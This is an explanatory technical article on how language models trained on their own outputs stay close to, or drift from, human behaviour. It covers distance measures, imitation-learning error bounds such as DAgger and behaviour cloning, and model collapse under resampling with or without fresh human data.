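# Training a model on its own outputs: which assumptions keep it close to human behaviour

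## What does it mean to learn from one's own outputs and stay close to people?

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, mostly by people, so its probabilities begin as an estimate of what a person would write next. Much of the later training uses text generated by a model, commonly called synthetic data. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert defines synthetic data very broadly, as any training data that an AI model generated in some part. According to Lambert, synthetic text has largely replaced human writing as the source of example answers, though leading laboratories still treat human judgements about which answer is better as a competitive advantage.

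Once a model trains on its own text, it is no longer obvious what keeps it close to people. That depends on what developers do with the outputs before training on them, and on how closeness is defined as a quantity.

### From one loop to four

Suppose a developer wants a model that solves mathematics problems. The developer first trains a model on solutions written by people. This is the base model, which has not yet been trained on its own outputs. The developer then randomly samples several solutions to each problem from the model, removes duplicates, and keeps the solutions whose final answers match the known ones. These become the next training set. *Self-Explore* (2024) describes this method, usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. If there is no answer key, the developer can instead rank the samples with a reward model (a second model that scores answers) and train on the top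 ones, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. One cycle of sampling, selecting and training is called a round.

DeepSeek ran a large round of this kind for its reasoning model R1. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the company gathered about 600,000 reasoning samples from a partly trained version of the model, keeping only correct responses, and added about 200,000 samples of other kinds.

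In the mathematics loop, people write only the problems and the first solutions. They influence later rounds only through the base model's probabilities and the filter. Other loops add different data to the training set, so a theorem about one loop may not hold for another.

The simplest loop has no filter. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes one in which, at each generation, the previous model writes a corpus and the next model comes from continued training on it. A control line uses the same starting model, token budget and optimisation procedure, but trains on fresh real text each time. Any further training changes a model somewhat, so without the control one would wrongly attribute all of the change to synthetic text. Unfiltered loops also differ in what data they keep. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025),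 which deals with diffusion models (a family of generators common in image synthesis), distinguishes a loop that trains only on the newest model's samples from one that also keeps the original real data and all earlier samples. Lambert regards model collapse, the loss of rare content over repeated rounds, as mostly a failure of unfiltered loops.

Selection depends on the verifier, which is the person, program or model that judges whether an output is acceptable. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts STaR, which keeps reasoning that ends in the correct answer, with Constitutional AI, which filters outputs by whether they follow safety principles. Some training loops have no outside verifier. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model answers each question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and the model is rewarded for agreeing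 with it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) traces related work in which a model grades its own responses.

Filtering a model's outputs with an answer key adds information that the model lacked. A majority vote selects the answer the model already tends to produce, so a mistake it makes most of the time wins the vote. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model acting as both generator and judge may amplify its own systematic biases. The forum post *Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures* raised the same worry early on, citing older image-classification work in which naive self-labelling hurt performance, though it noted that experiments on language models had so far found more benefit than harm. Neither filter checks whether outputs stay close to what people would write. An answer key, for example, accepts any solution with the right result, including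 one that no person would have written.

Model outputs can also enter a training set unintentionally, through the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It ranges from 11.6 percent on the most heavily linked domains to 27.5 percent on the least linked, which are mostly small-business and personal sites. These estimates count pages, and they treat a page that a person wrote and a model edited the same as one that a model wrote entirely, so they do not measure the proportion of model text in any training set.

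Data that researchers buy as human has the same problem on a smaller scale. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from online workers. Forty-four had noticed answers that seemed to be written by a language model, and about six of those 44 left such answers in their data without special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection is not yet feasible. This complicates any result that assumes a supply of fresh human data, meaning new examples drawn from people in later rounds.

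In the remaining case, a person writes a demonstration with the model's help. For the original ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) asked human trainers to write both sides of a conversation and gave them model-written suggestions. It is hard to say how much of such text is the person's own. *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) reports that in CoAuthor, a dataset of pieces that people wrote with suggestions from the early model GPT-3, writers accepted 72.3 percent of the suggestions yet wrote 72.6 percent of the text themselves.

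In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) built a training method on this arrangement. A human expert splits a hard question into subquestions, passes them to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then trains to predict the combined answers. At first the model's subanswers are useless, so the expert is effectively working alone. Later the expert mostly coordinates the copies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines one form of this method, imitative amplification, as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model. The target changes as the model improves, so staying close to it differs from staying close to an unaided person. The 2018 experiments used a hand-coded algorithm in place of the human expert, so they show that such a loop can be stable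 on small algorithmic tasks but leave open whether people could fill the expert's role.

### Close to which policy?

Discussions of self-training shift between three reference points for the word "close". People usually mean close to the human policy, which is the probability that the people the model imitates would give each answer, or each next token, in a given context. Developers can't observe these probabilities directly and have only samples of what people wrote.

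The base model is an estimate of the human policy made from those samples. A training method that penalizes moving away from a reference model needs one whose probabilities a program can compute, and the base model's probabilities can be computed exactly for any text. Such a penalty limits the distance from the human policy only to the extent that the base model is a good estimate of it.

The previous round's model is a much weaker anchor, because small changes can compound. Suppose people take some action in 1 percent of cases, the base model matches them, and each round can raise the probability of any action by at most a tenth of its previous value. After ten rounds within this limit, the action's probability could reach 2.6 percent (1.1 to the tenth power is about 2.59).

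Some training recipes move the reference point or drop the penalty for drifting from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own report, describes a penalty on distance from a reference model and notes that the model can diverge a good deal from its initial reference over thousands of training steps. The developers therefore periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model, which reset the measured distance to zero each time. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for training models to reason with tools, gives the penalty a weight of 0.0. It still uses clipping to limit how much the probabilities may change, but nothing in its loss pulls the model back towards a fixed starting point.

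### Three measures of distance

For example, a query might have three possible answers, the third of which is harmful advice. People give these answers with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the model gives them with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.01. It equals the largest difference between the model and people in the probability of any set of answers, which here is one percentage point.

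KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is an average of logarithms. From model to people, it takes the model's probability of each answer, divides by the human probability, takes the logarithm, and weights the result by how often the model gives that answer:

KL(model to human) = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.90) + 0.08 ln(0.08/0.09) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.01) ≈ 0 − 0.0094 + 0.0139 ≈ 0.0044 nats

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. The largest probability ratio measures the worst single case instead of an average, and here it is 0.02 / 0.01 = 2.

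So the model gives the harmful advice twice as often as people do, even though the total variation and the KL divergence are both tiny. Over a million such queries, people would give it about 10,000 times and the model about 20,000 times.

| Human probabilities | Model probabilities | Total variation | KL, model to human | KL, human to model | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0044 | 0.0037 | 2 |
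| 0.90, 0.0999, 0.0001 | 0.90, 0.0990, 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.0014 | 0.0007 | 10 |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.0105 | infinite |

In the second row, the harmful answer becomes ten times as frequent, yet total variation and both KL figures are smaller than in the first row because the answer was so rare to start with. In the third row, people never give the harmful answer, so the KL divergence from model to people is infinite, while the divergence from people to model is about 0.01 nats.

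That asymmetry matters in practice because ordinary training on human examples reduces the human-to-model figure, the one that hardly reacts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows the consequence with a construction like the third row. It distinguishes a trusted policy (the people), a base policy that imitates it, and a proposed policy produced by further training. Suppose the base and proposed policies are both the model in that row. The KL divergence from the proposed policy to the base is then zero, and from the people to the base it is 0.0105 nats, but from the proposed policy to the people it is infinite. Two small KL divergences therefore don't guarantee a small third one. Total variation does give that guarantee, but Cohen and colleagues consider it a worse constraint because it can permit actions that are impossible under the base policy,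 which a finite KL divergence from the base policy rules out.

These measures constrain one another in only one direction. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) places KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest ratio in a single family, in which KL divergence never exceeds that logarithm. Pinsker's inequality then limits total variation to at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For 0.0044 nats, that limit is 0.047, and the true value was 0.01. However, *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (2015) notes that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL divergence is arbitrarily high.

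### What a conditional guarantee gives

Most results in this field bound some distance between the model and people, provided certain assumptions hold. How useful the bound is depends heavily on which distance it limits. For example, suppose people commit an act once in 10,000 queries, and a theorem gives one of the three bounds in the first row of the table. A total variation of at most 0.01 allows the model to commit the act with probability 0.0101, about a hundred times the human rate. A KL divergence from model to human of at most 0.0044 nats allows about 0.0021, or 21 times the human rate. A largest ratio of at most 2 allows 0.0002, twice the human rate.

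A bound's assumptions deserve as much attention as its size. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) study an imitator that can ask its demonstrator for help. They prove that any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout has a bounded probability when the imitator acts. They assume nothing about the environment, but they do assume that the demonstrator's true policy belongs to a known, countable class of possibilities, a version of what statisticians call realisability. If that assumption fails, the proof no longer limits the distance between imitator and demonstrator, though the distance may still be small.

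One reason to keep a model close to human behaviour is that rewards are imperfect. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that if a reward departs from what its designers want, even rarely, a system that pursues it hard can produce very bad outcomes. They consider holding the system near familiar behaviour a reasonable precaution, though it reduces performance somewhat. The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* goes further and suggests recording what a group of people do at a keyboard, learning their policy, and running many fast copies of it instead of building anything more ambitious. Closeness also matters for reasons unrelated to danger. A social scientist who collects answers to learn what people think needs the human distribution of answers, including rare opinions. Respondents to the crowdsourcing survey complained that model-written answers were more homogeneous.

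But a model that stays close to people also picks up their faults. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to its trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It also pointed out that the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, whereas a demonstration reflects what the person knows. Even a careful demonstrator can therefore teach a model to answer with confidence it has no basis for. One commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* objected that people are not reliably safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so imitations of them would not be either. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues assume only that people reliably avoid the particular outcomes the constraint is meant to prevent. On that reading, limiting a model to at most twice the human rate gives a good deal of protection against acts that almost nobody commits, but very little against mistakes that people make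 every day.

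## How close is a model to people before it trains on itself?

A base model only estimates the human policy, so some of its next-token probabilities are wrong before it trains on its own outputs. These errors can compound during generation, because each token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next.

Most of the relevant theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. For a language model, the experts are the people who wrote the training text, and each action is a token. Early theory predicted that the gap between model and people could grow steeply with the length of the text. Newer results show that it doesn't have to, but they depend on an assumption that may well fail for language models.

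### How small errors compound

Suppose an expert always takes the same action in a given situation. A learner trains on a fixed record of the expert's behaviour, a method called behaviour cloning or offline imitation. In the situations the expert encountered, the learner picks a different action at a fraction e of steps. The task lasts T steps (the horizon), and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the gap between the learner's total penalty and the expert's can grow with the square of T.

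The argument is short. Until its first mistake, the learner follows a path the expert would have taken, so the measured error rates apply. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most the error rate at that step, written e_t. After that mistake the learner may be in a situation that no demonstration covers. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T in total. The error rates average e, so they add up to Te:

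extra cost ≤ (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_T) × T = Te × T = eT²

No better general bound exists, apart from constant factors. For example, suppose each bit in a string should repeat the one before, and a learner miscopies one bit in 1,000 on average. If it reads from a correct string, it gets an average of one bit wrong in 1,000. If it reads its own output, one miscopied bit makes every later bit wrong until a second miscopy reverses the error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a formula from earlier work on sequence prediction that fits this case and gives about 284 wrong bits out of 1,000.

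Most mistakes in ordinary text do much less damage, since a writer can misspell a word and still finish the paragraph sensibly. The eT² bound is for the worst task at a given error rate, and the damage on a typical task may be far smaller.

### Expert labels for the learner's own contexts

The learner goes wrong in situations missing from its data, so Ross and colleagues proposed collecting data in those situations. In their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the developer first trains a learner on the expert's demonstrations, then runs it, records the situations it gets into, and asks the expert what to do in each one. The developer adds these labelled situations to the earlier data, retrains the learner on all of it, and repeats the cycle.

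The improved bound depends on how much one mistake adds to the total cost when an expert takes over afterwards. Suppose the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts from then on. Handing over one step later changes the cost only if the two would have acted differently at that step. Let u be the most that one such difference can add to the cost when the expert handles every later step, and let e now be the error rate in the situations the learner reaches. Moving the handover from the start to the end takes T of these one-step delays, so the learner's cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTe.

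A driver who drifts towards the edge of a lane can steer back within a few steps, so u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the task even for an expert, u can be as large as T, and the bound is eT² again. The table compares the bounds for an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Steps | Bound from fixed demonstrations (eT²) | Actual cost if one mistake ruins every later step | Bound with recovery (uTe, u = 3) |
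|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 3 |

At 1,000 steps the first bound equals the largest possible cost, so it gives no information. The last column is somewhat optimistic because it uses the same error rate as the others, and a learner may find it harder to match the expert in the odd situations it creates than in the expert's usual ones. DAgger's theorem guarantees only a learner that does nearly as well, on its own situations, as the best single policy available to it could have done on all the situations gathered. The method also needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. Ross and colleagues tested it on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both.

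In both DAgger and self-training, the learner produces the contexts, but in DAgger an expert provides the labels. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes its own labels and the answer key only filters them. If a developer ran DAgger with the learner's own actions as labels, the error rate e would be zero because the learner agrees with itself, and the proof would bound only the learner's distance from itself. So DAgger's guarantee doesn't support training on self-generated answers, even when both methods start from the same self-generated contexts.

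Expert labels are expensive when the expert is a person and the contexts are long. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a post for Scale AI, Lauffer applies the idea to software-engineering agents, which have to recover from their own mistakes over many turns. He notes that their expert data may come from people or from a stronger language model. If it comes from a stronger model, the corrections make the learner behave more like that model, which may itself behave differently from people. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda analysed an imitator that saves effort by asking for help only when it is unsure.

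### A bound without the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a fixed record of demonstrations need not be the problem that DAgger suggests it is. They analysed the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to each demonstrated token.

Their theorem needs a list of M candidate policies, n complete and independent demonstrations, and a learner that picks the candidate with the lowest total loss. It also assumes realisability, meaning that the true human policy is on the list. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

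D ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n

D is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the people's probabilities for whole answers. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. The total variation distance is at most the square root of D. Answer length does not appear in the bound.

The proof takes three steps.

1. A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Adding up the losses on the tokens therefore gives the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability, and the learner is picking the candidate that makes the complete demonstrations most likely.
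2. Compare a wrong candidate, at squared distance D, with the true human policy. For each human answer, take the square root of the candidate's probability divided by the human probability. On average this is 1 − D/2. Multiplied over n independent answers, the average is (1 − D/2) to the power n, which is at most exp(−nD/2). The candidate can beat the human policy only if the product reaches 1. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average, the chance of that is also at most exp(−nD/2).
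3. There are fewer than M wrong candidates. If D is larger than 2 ln(M/δ)/n, each one has a chance below δ/M of winning, so the chance that any of these distant candidates wins is below δ. The human policy is itself in the competition, so the winner is either the human policy or a candidate within the bound.

The older argument started from a given per-step error and bounded the damage it could do. This proof directly bounds the mismatch over whole answers. A longer demonstration gives a flawed candidate more chances to make mistakes, but it also contains more evidence against that candidate.

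The horizon, T, can still matter in two ways. If a task adds up losses over every step, the total possible loss grows with T, because the theorem limits the mismatch between answers but not how much loss a mismatch can cause. If a learner has separate parameters for every step, the list of candidates also grows with T. Language models avoid this second problem because they use the same parameters at every position.

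For example, if M is one million, δ is 5 percent and n is 10,000, then D is at most 0.0034 and the total variation distance is at most 0.058, whether the answers have ten tokens or ten thousand. If people commit some act in one answer in 10,000, these bounds allow the model to commit it in about 46 in 10,000. Raising n to a million demonstrations would lower that limit to about 2.5 in 10,000. The theorem ensures that acts people never commit are rare in the model's answers, but it doesn't rule them out, so the largest ratio between the model's probability and the human one can still be infinite.

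Real models involve far longer lists. A model with a billion parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has a ln M of about 22 billion. Reducing D to 0.01 would then take about 4.4 trillion complete, independent demonstrations. Counting every possible setting of the parameters probably overstates how much data such a model needs, but the theorem still provides no numerical guarantee for any language model in use. It does show that length alone does not force an imitator's errors to compound.

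### When no candidate matches people

The third step of the proof fails if the human policy is not on the list. Rohatgi and colleagues think this is a natural worry for language models, since a model of limited capacity has to represent something as complex as all the text on the internet. They ask how far the learner can end up from the human policy when the best candidate on the list is close to that policy but doesn't match it exactly.

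With the logarithmic loss, the learner's distance from people can again depend on answer length. In some constructed cases, the best candidate has a small squared distance from people, but the learner picks one whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to T, the number of tokens in an answer. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.0001 and answers have 1,000 tokens, the learner's can be around 0.1.

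The candidate with the lowest loss can be further from people than another candidate. Suppose one human answer in 10,000 is in a style that the closest candidate handles badly, so that it gives each token a tenth of the human probability. Over 1,000 tokens, this adds about 2,300 nats to its loss on that answer, or 0.23 nats per answer on average. A second candidate that is slightly wrong everywhere, with 0.20 nats of added loss on every answer, has the lower loss and is selected. Yet the closest candidate's squared distance from people is about 0.0001, and the second candidate's is about 0.1. The logarithmic loss adds up the error at every token of the rare answer, whereas the distance counts that answer once.

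Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the multiplier is limited to roughly T times the logarithm of W if people's probability for a token is never more than W times any candidate's. Without that condition, the best candidate can be ruled out because it gives zero probability to a single demonstrated token, which makes its loss infinite.

Changing the loss does not remove the problem, because the paper proves that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token incurs the factor of T on some task, even with unlimited data. The proof also covers forward training, a forerunner of DAgger in which the developer trains one policy per step on situations that the earlier policies reached. The paper acknowledges a weakness in this result, which is that the best candidate's squared distance from people in the constructed task is only 2 to the power −T. For 1,000 tokens that is far too small to matter,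 even after multiplying by 1,000, so nobody knows how much the barrier matters at realistic levels of mismatch.

An existing statistical method, the ρ-estimator, could in principle do better. It compares candidates in pairs by the ratio of their probabilities for whole answers, using a formula that stops any single answer from dominating. Its error stays within a constant factor of the best candidate's, however long the answers are. But it has to search over pairs of candidates, which makes it impractical for large models. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient algorithm can get close to a constant factor, even for a simplified family of language models with fixed features. The data therefore contain enough information to avoid compounding, but extracting it may take too much computation.

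### Demonstrations with mistakes in them

On-policy distillation often works better than cloning a fixed record, although the theorem of Foster and colleagues suggests that developers should gain little from a more elaborate method than cloning. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer, a teacher model gives its own probabilities at each point in the student's text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This follows DAgger's pattern, with the teacher model as the expert.

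Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, observe that the advantage appears even when student and teacher share an architecture, so a student too small to represent its teacher would explain only part of the gap. They propose noise as another explanation. In their model, the expert takes the intended action with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise draws one from a noise distribution. The learner sees only these noisy actions but has to match the noise-free expert.

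A learner that has only fixed demonstrations needs a number of them that grows in proportion to (1/(1 − η))^(T + 2), where η is the noise rate and T is the number of steps, even if it knows exactly what the noise is like. At a noise rate of 1 percent, that multiplies the requirement by about 2.8 for 100 steps and by about 24,000 for 1,000 steps. This happens because only about one demonstration in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps without a slip, and after a slip the rest of the demonstration may show only situations that the clean expert would never reach. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case no offline method avoids this growth.

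If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert about situations the learner itself reaches, an error in one reply no longer affects the situations that follow. The requirement then grows only polynomially with length, and it need not grow at all if the noise does not strongly favour actions the clean policies rarely use. When the noise is unknown, the guarantee requires a clean expert that always acts the same way, noise that never concentrates too heavily on one action, and a limit on the noise rate.

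The paper's experiments are small, but they show large differences between training methods. In the first, a small student model was trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out its working. The expert went wrong with probability 0.2 at each token, and after one error it produced only noise. The student reached perfect accuracy with two versions of the paper's method, but learned nothing from offline training or standard on-policy distillation after more than a million interactions. The paper's method always has the student write its most probable token, whereas standard on-policy distillation samples from the student. Sampling probably produced early errors, after which this expert's replies were useless.

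The second experiment used grade-school math problems, with a one-billion-parameter teacher and a student about a quarter of that size. Every on-policy method clearly beat offline training when the teacher sampled normally, with 59.89 percent accuracy. When the teacher's sampling was so random that its accuracy was 0 percent, the student learned with only one version of the new method.

This exponential penalty applies to imitating people only when the developer wants to recover what they would have written without mistakes. A developer who wants to match people as they write, including their typos and slips, can treat the noisy expert as the target, and the theorem of Foster and colleagues applies as before, given realisability. On-policy distillation measures closeness to its teacher. If the developer trained that teacher with rewards, a student that copies it perfectly also copies any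 departure from human behaviour that the rewards introduced.

### Answering correctly without answering like people

A model has less to learn if it only needs to answer correctly than if it must answer as people do. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a learner that is shown one good answer to each training question and must produce good answers to new questions. Foster and colleagues assume that the policy of the demonstrator, who supplies the answers, is on a known list, whereas Joshi and colleagues assume only that the rule for what counts as a good answer is on a known list. The demonstrator may choose among good answers in any way.

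If the demonstrations are always correct, assuming a short list of possible rules for correct answers is weaker than assuming a short list of possible demonstrators. Any list of demonstrators can be turned into a list of rules that is at most as long, with each demonstrator replaced by a rule that accepts exactly the answers that demonstrator might give. But a short list of rules can allow a very long list of demonstrators. If 100 questions have ten correct answers each, a single rule describes which answers are correct, but there are 1,023 to the hundredth power possible demonstrators, even counting only those who choose evenly among some subset of the correct answers to each question.

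Joshi and colleagues give a learner whose error scales with the logarithm of the number of rules, divided by the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many correct answers each question has. They also prove that choosing the policy that makes the demonstrations most likely, as ordinary training does, can fail in this setting, because it depends on learning the demonstrator's habits, which may be too complicated to learn under this assumption.

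For the same reason, the guarantee does not cover human-like behaviour. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and people give the first 99 percent of the time. A learner that always gives the second has perfect accuracy, but its answers are at a total variation distance of 0.99 from people's. Joshi and colleagues say that matching the demonstrator's distribution is impossible under their assumption, and they argue that users mostly want one good answer anyway. That argument is reasonable for a mathematics olympiad, but less so for a developer who relies on human habits to keep a model from doing things that the scoring rule fails to penalise.

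Rohatgi and colleagues use the fact that the total variation distance between a model and people equals the most by which the model's average score can fall below people's, across all ways of scoring whole answers between 0 and 1. A model close to people in this distance therefore does nearly as well as they do under every such scoring. The learner of Joshi and colleagues has to do well only under the true scoring rule, and only if that rule was on the list.

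Imperfect demonstrators widen the difference between learning to score well and learning to answer as people do. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, consider a question with two possible answers, where the demonstrator gives the correct one 52 percent of the time. To get within one percentage point of that accuracy with a single answer, a learner has to detect which answer is slightly more common, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. If it may give two answers and the better one counts, it can give both without estimating which is more common. They prove that, in general, allowing two or more answers reduces the number of demonstrations needed from the order of one over the square of the permitted error to one over the error. The learner achieves this without fitting the demonstrator's distribution,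 so its answers can score well even if their frequencies are unrelated to how often people would give them.

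## What happens when a model is retrained on its outputs without selection?

If a developer samples text from a base model and trains the next model on all of it, the second model learns the first one's errors as if they were patterns in human writing, and adds sampling errors of its own. Enough rounds of this lead to model collapse, in which rare content disappears and the frequencies of everything else drift from those in human writing. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) credits Shumailov and colleagues (2024) with introducing the idea. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which Shumailov and colleagues trained small generative models on data that included some of the models' outputs and saw diversity decline.

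The speed of the decline depends mainly on how much text each round uses and how much of it is new human writing. Considering a single token is enough to work out both effects.

### One token, resampled

Suppose people write a certain token with probability p in some context. A developer collects n human examples of that context and sets the model's probability to the fraction that contain the token. The developer then draws n samples from the model, resets the probability in the same way, and repeats.

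Averaged over many possible runs, the frequency stays at p, because each round's expected count matches the current estimate. The uncertainty about the next draw does not stay the same. For a frequency f, that uncertainty is f(1 − f), which is zero when the token always appears or never does. After a round of n samples, the new frequency f′ satisfies

average of f′(1 − f′) = f − [f² + f(1 − f)/n] = f(1 − f)(1 − 1/n)

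With n samples per round, the expected uncertainty about whether a token appears is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round. With 100 samples, it halves in about 69 rounds. Eventually the token either always appears or never does. Because its average probability across runs stays at its starting value p, it ends up always appearing in a fraction p of runs and vanishes in the rest. Population geneticists call the same process genetic drift.

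Rare tokens disappear much sooner. A token with p = 0.01 is absent from 100 human samples with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The model's estimate of its probability is then zero, so the model never writes the token and no later round brings it back. After ten rounds of sampling, one from people and nine from successive models, the token has disappeared in a little over 80 percent of runs. In the runs where it survives, its average frequency is about six times the human one, which keeps the average over all runs at 0.01. If the token stands for a harmful answer, a developer who runs the loop once gets either no harmful answers or far too many, even though the average over many runs would be correct.

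With larger samples, common tokens barely drift. At a million samples per round, the uncertainty takes about 690,000 rounds to halve. But a token that people write once in a million times still has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in the first sample.

Unlike the model in this example, a real language model shares parameters across contexts. It also gives every token at least a tiny probability, so a lost token can in principle return.

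### Adding fresh human data

Now suppose that a share s of each round's samples comes from people and the rest from the latest model. If the current estimate is f, the new samples contain the token with probability sp + (1 − s)f. The old error therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − s, and its variance V (the average squared error) by a factor of (1 − s)². The new sampling error averages [p(1 − p) − (1 − s)²V]/n. Adding the two gives

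next V = p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n)(1 − s)² V

The variance stops growing when both sides are equal, which happens at

steady V = [p(1 − p)/n] / [1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − s)²]

The numerator is the variance after one round of purely human data. For s = 0.1 and large n, the denominator is about 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the steady variance is about 5.3 times the variance after one purely human round. The table shows results for a token that people write 1 percent of the time, with 10,000 samples per round.

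| Fresh human share | Steady variance, as a multiple of one round's | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.70 |
| 0% | 10,000 | 9.9 |

Even 1 percent of fresh human data prevents the worst outcome, although the typical error in a token's frequency is still nearly as large as the frequency. Fresh data also lets lost tokens return. If each round uses 100 samples, 10 of them human, a lost token that makes up 1 percent of human data has a 9.5 percent chance of reappearing in each round.

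*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) proves the same recursion for the total squared error over a whole vocabulary. The recursion suggests that moderate contamination does little harm through this mechanism. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 24 percent of web pages. If the same share of each training set came from the previous model, the steady variance would be only about 6 percent higher than with purely human data. This comparison is rough because the 24 percent is a share of pages, not tokens, and the AI text on those pages comes from many models.

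Later models in this loop are never better than the first if the sample size stays constant, but they can improve if it grows. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that if the human share stays above some fixed level, the error eventually falls to zero for any sample size that grows without limit. The human share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly and the samples grow fast enough. For example, a share of 1/t in round t works if the sample size grows as t². People then supply about t new samples in round t, so the amount of human data keeps growing even as its share shrinks.

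Guaranteeing an improvement in every round takes much more data. At a human share of 10 percent, their sufficient condition requires each training set to be about 5.26 times as large as the last.

With no fresh human data, growing the dataset can limit the damage but can't produce an improvement. Bakshi and Chakraborty explain why with a more general theorem. Suppose the second dataset contains no information about people beyond what was in the first, and the developer knows how the first dataset generates the second. Suppose also that the loss is convex, meaning that an average of two estimates never has a higher loss than the average of their losses. Then for any estimate made from the second dataset, the developer can make one from the first that is at least as good, by averaging the second-round estimate over all the synthetic datasets the first could have generated. The theorem compares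 the best uses of each dataset, so synthetic text could still help a developer whose first training method was poor. The theorem also doesn't apply when a verifier filters the outputs using outside knowledge.

### Keeping the old data

Developers don't have to throw away the earlier text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proposed accumulating data over the rounds instead of replacing it. In the token example, suppose the developer adds n model samples to the pile each round and estimates the frequency from the whole pile. The second batch makes up half of the data, so its sampling error moves the estimate by half as much as it would alone. The third batch moves it by a third as much, and so on. Variances scale with the square of these fractions, so the total is at most

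one-round variance × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = one-round variance × π²/6

When each round's outputs are added to the earlier data, the variance stays within about 1.64 times that of one round, however long the loop runs, even without fresh human data. Amin and colleagues derive the same constant for estimating the average of almost any distribution. Accumulation also protects rare tokens that appeared in the first human sample, because that sample stays in the training data, but tokens the sample missed never appear.

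The result depends on the developer keeping the original human data and adding batches of similar size. If each batch were ten times as large as all the existing data, the original human text would soon make up almost none of the total. The estimate might still be accurate, since very large batches have little sampling error. Bakshi and Chakraborty find that accumulating data has no extra benefit once the sample size grows every round.

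Accumulating data works better when each round includes new human data. Amin and colleagues calculate how fast the variance falls when each round's batch mixes new human and model samples and the developer weights all samples equally. If less than half of each batch comes from the model, the variance falls in proportion to one over the number of rounds, as it would with purely human data, but it is larger by a constant factor. If more than half does, the variance falls more slowly. Halving the typical error takes four times as many rounds when the model supplies less than half of each batch, and about 1,000 times as many when it supplies 90 percent.

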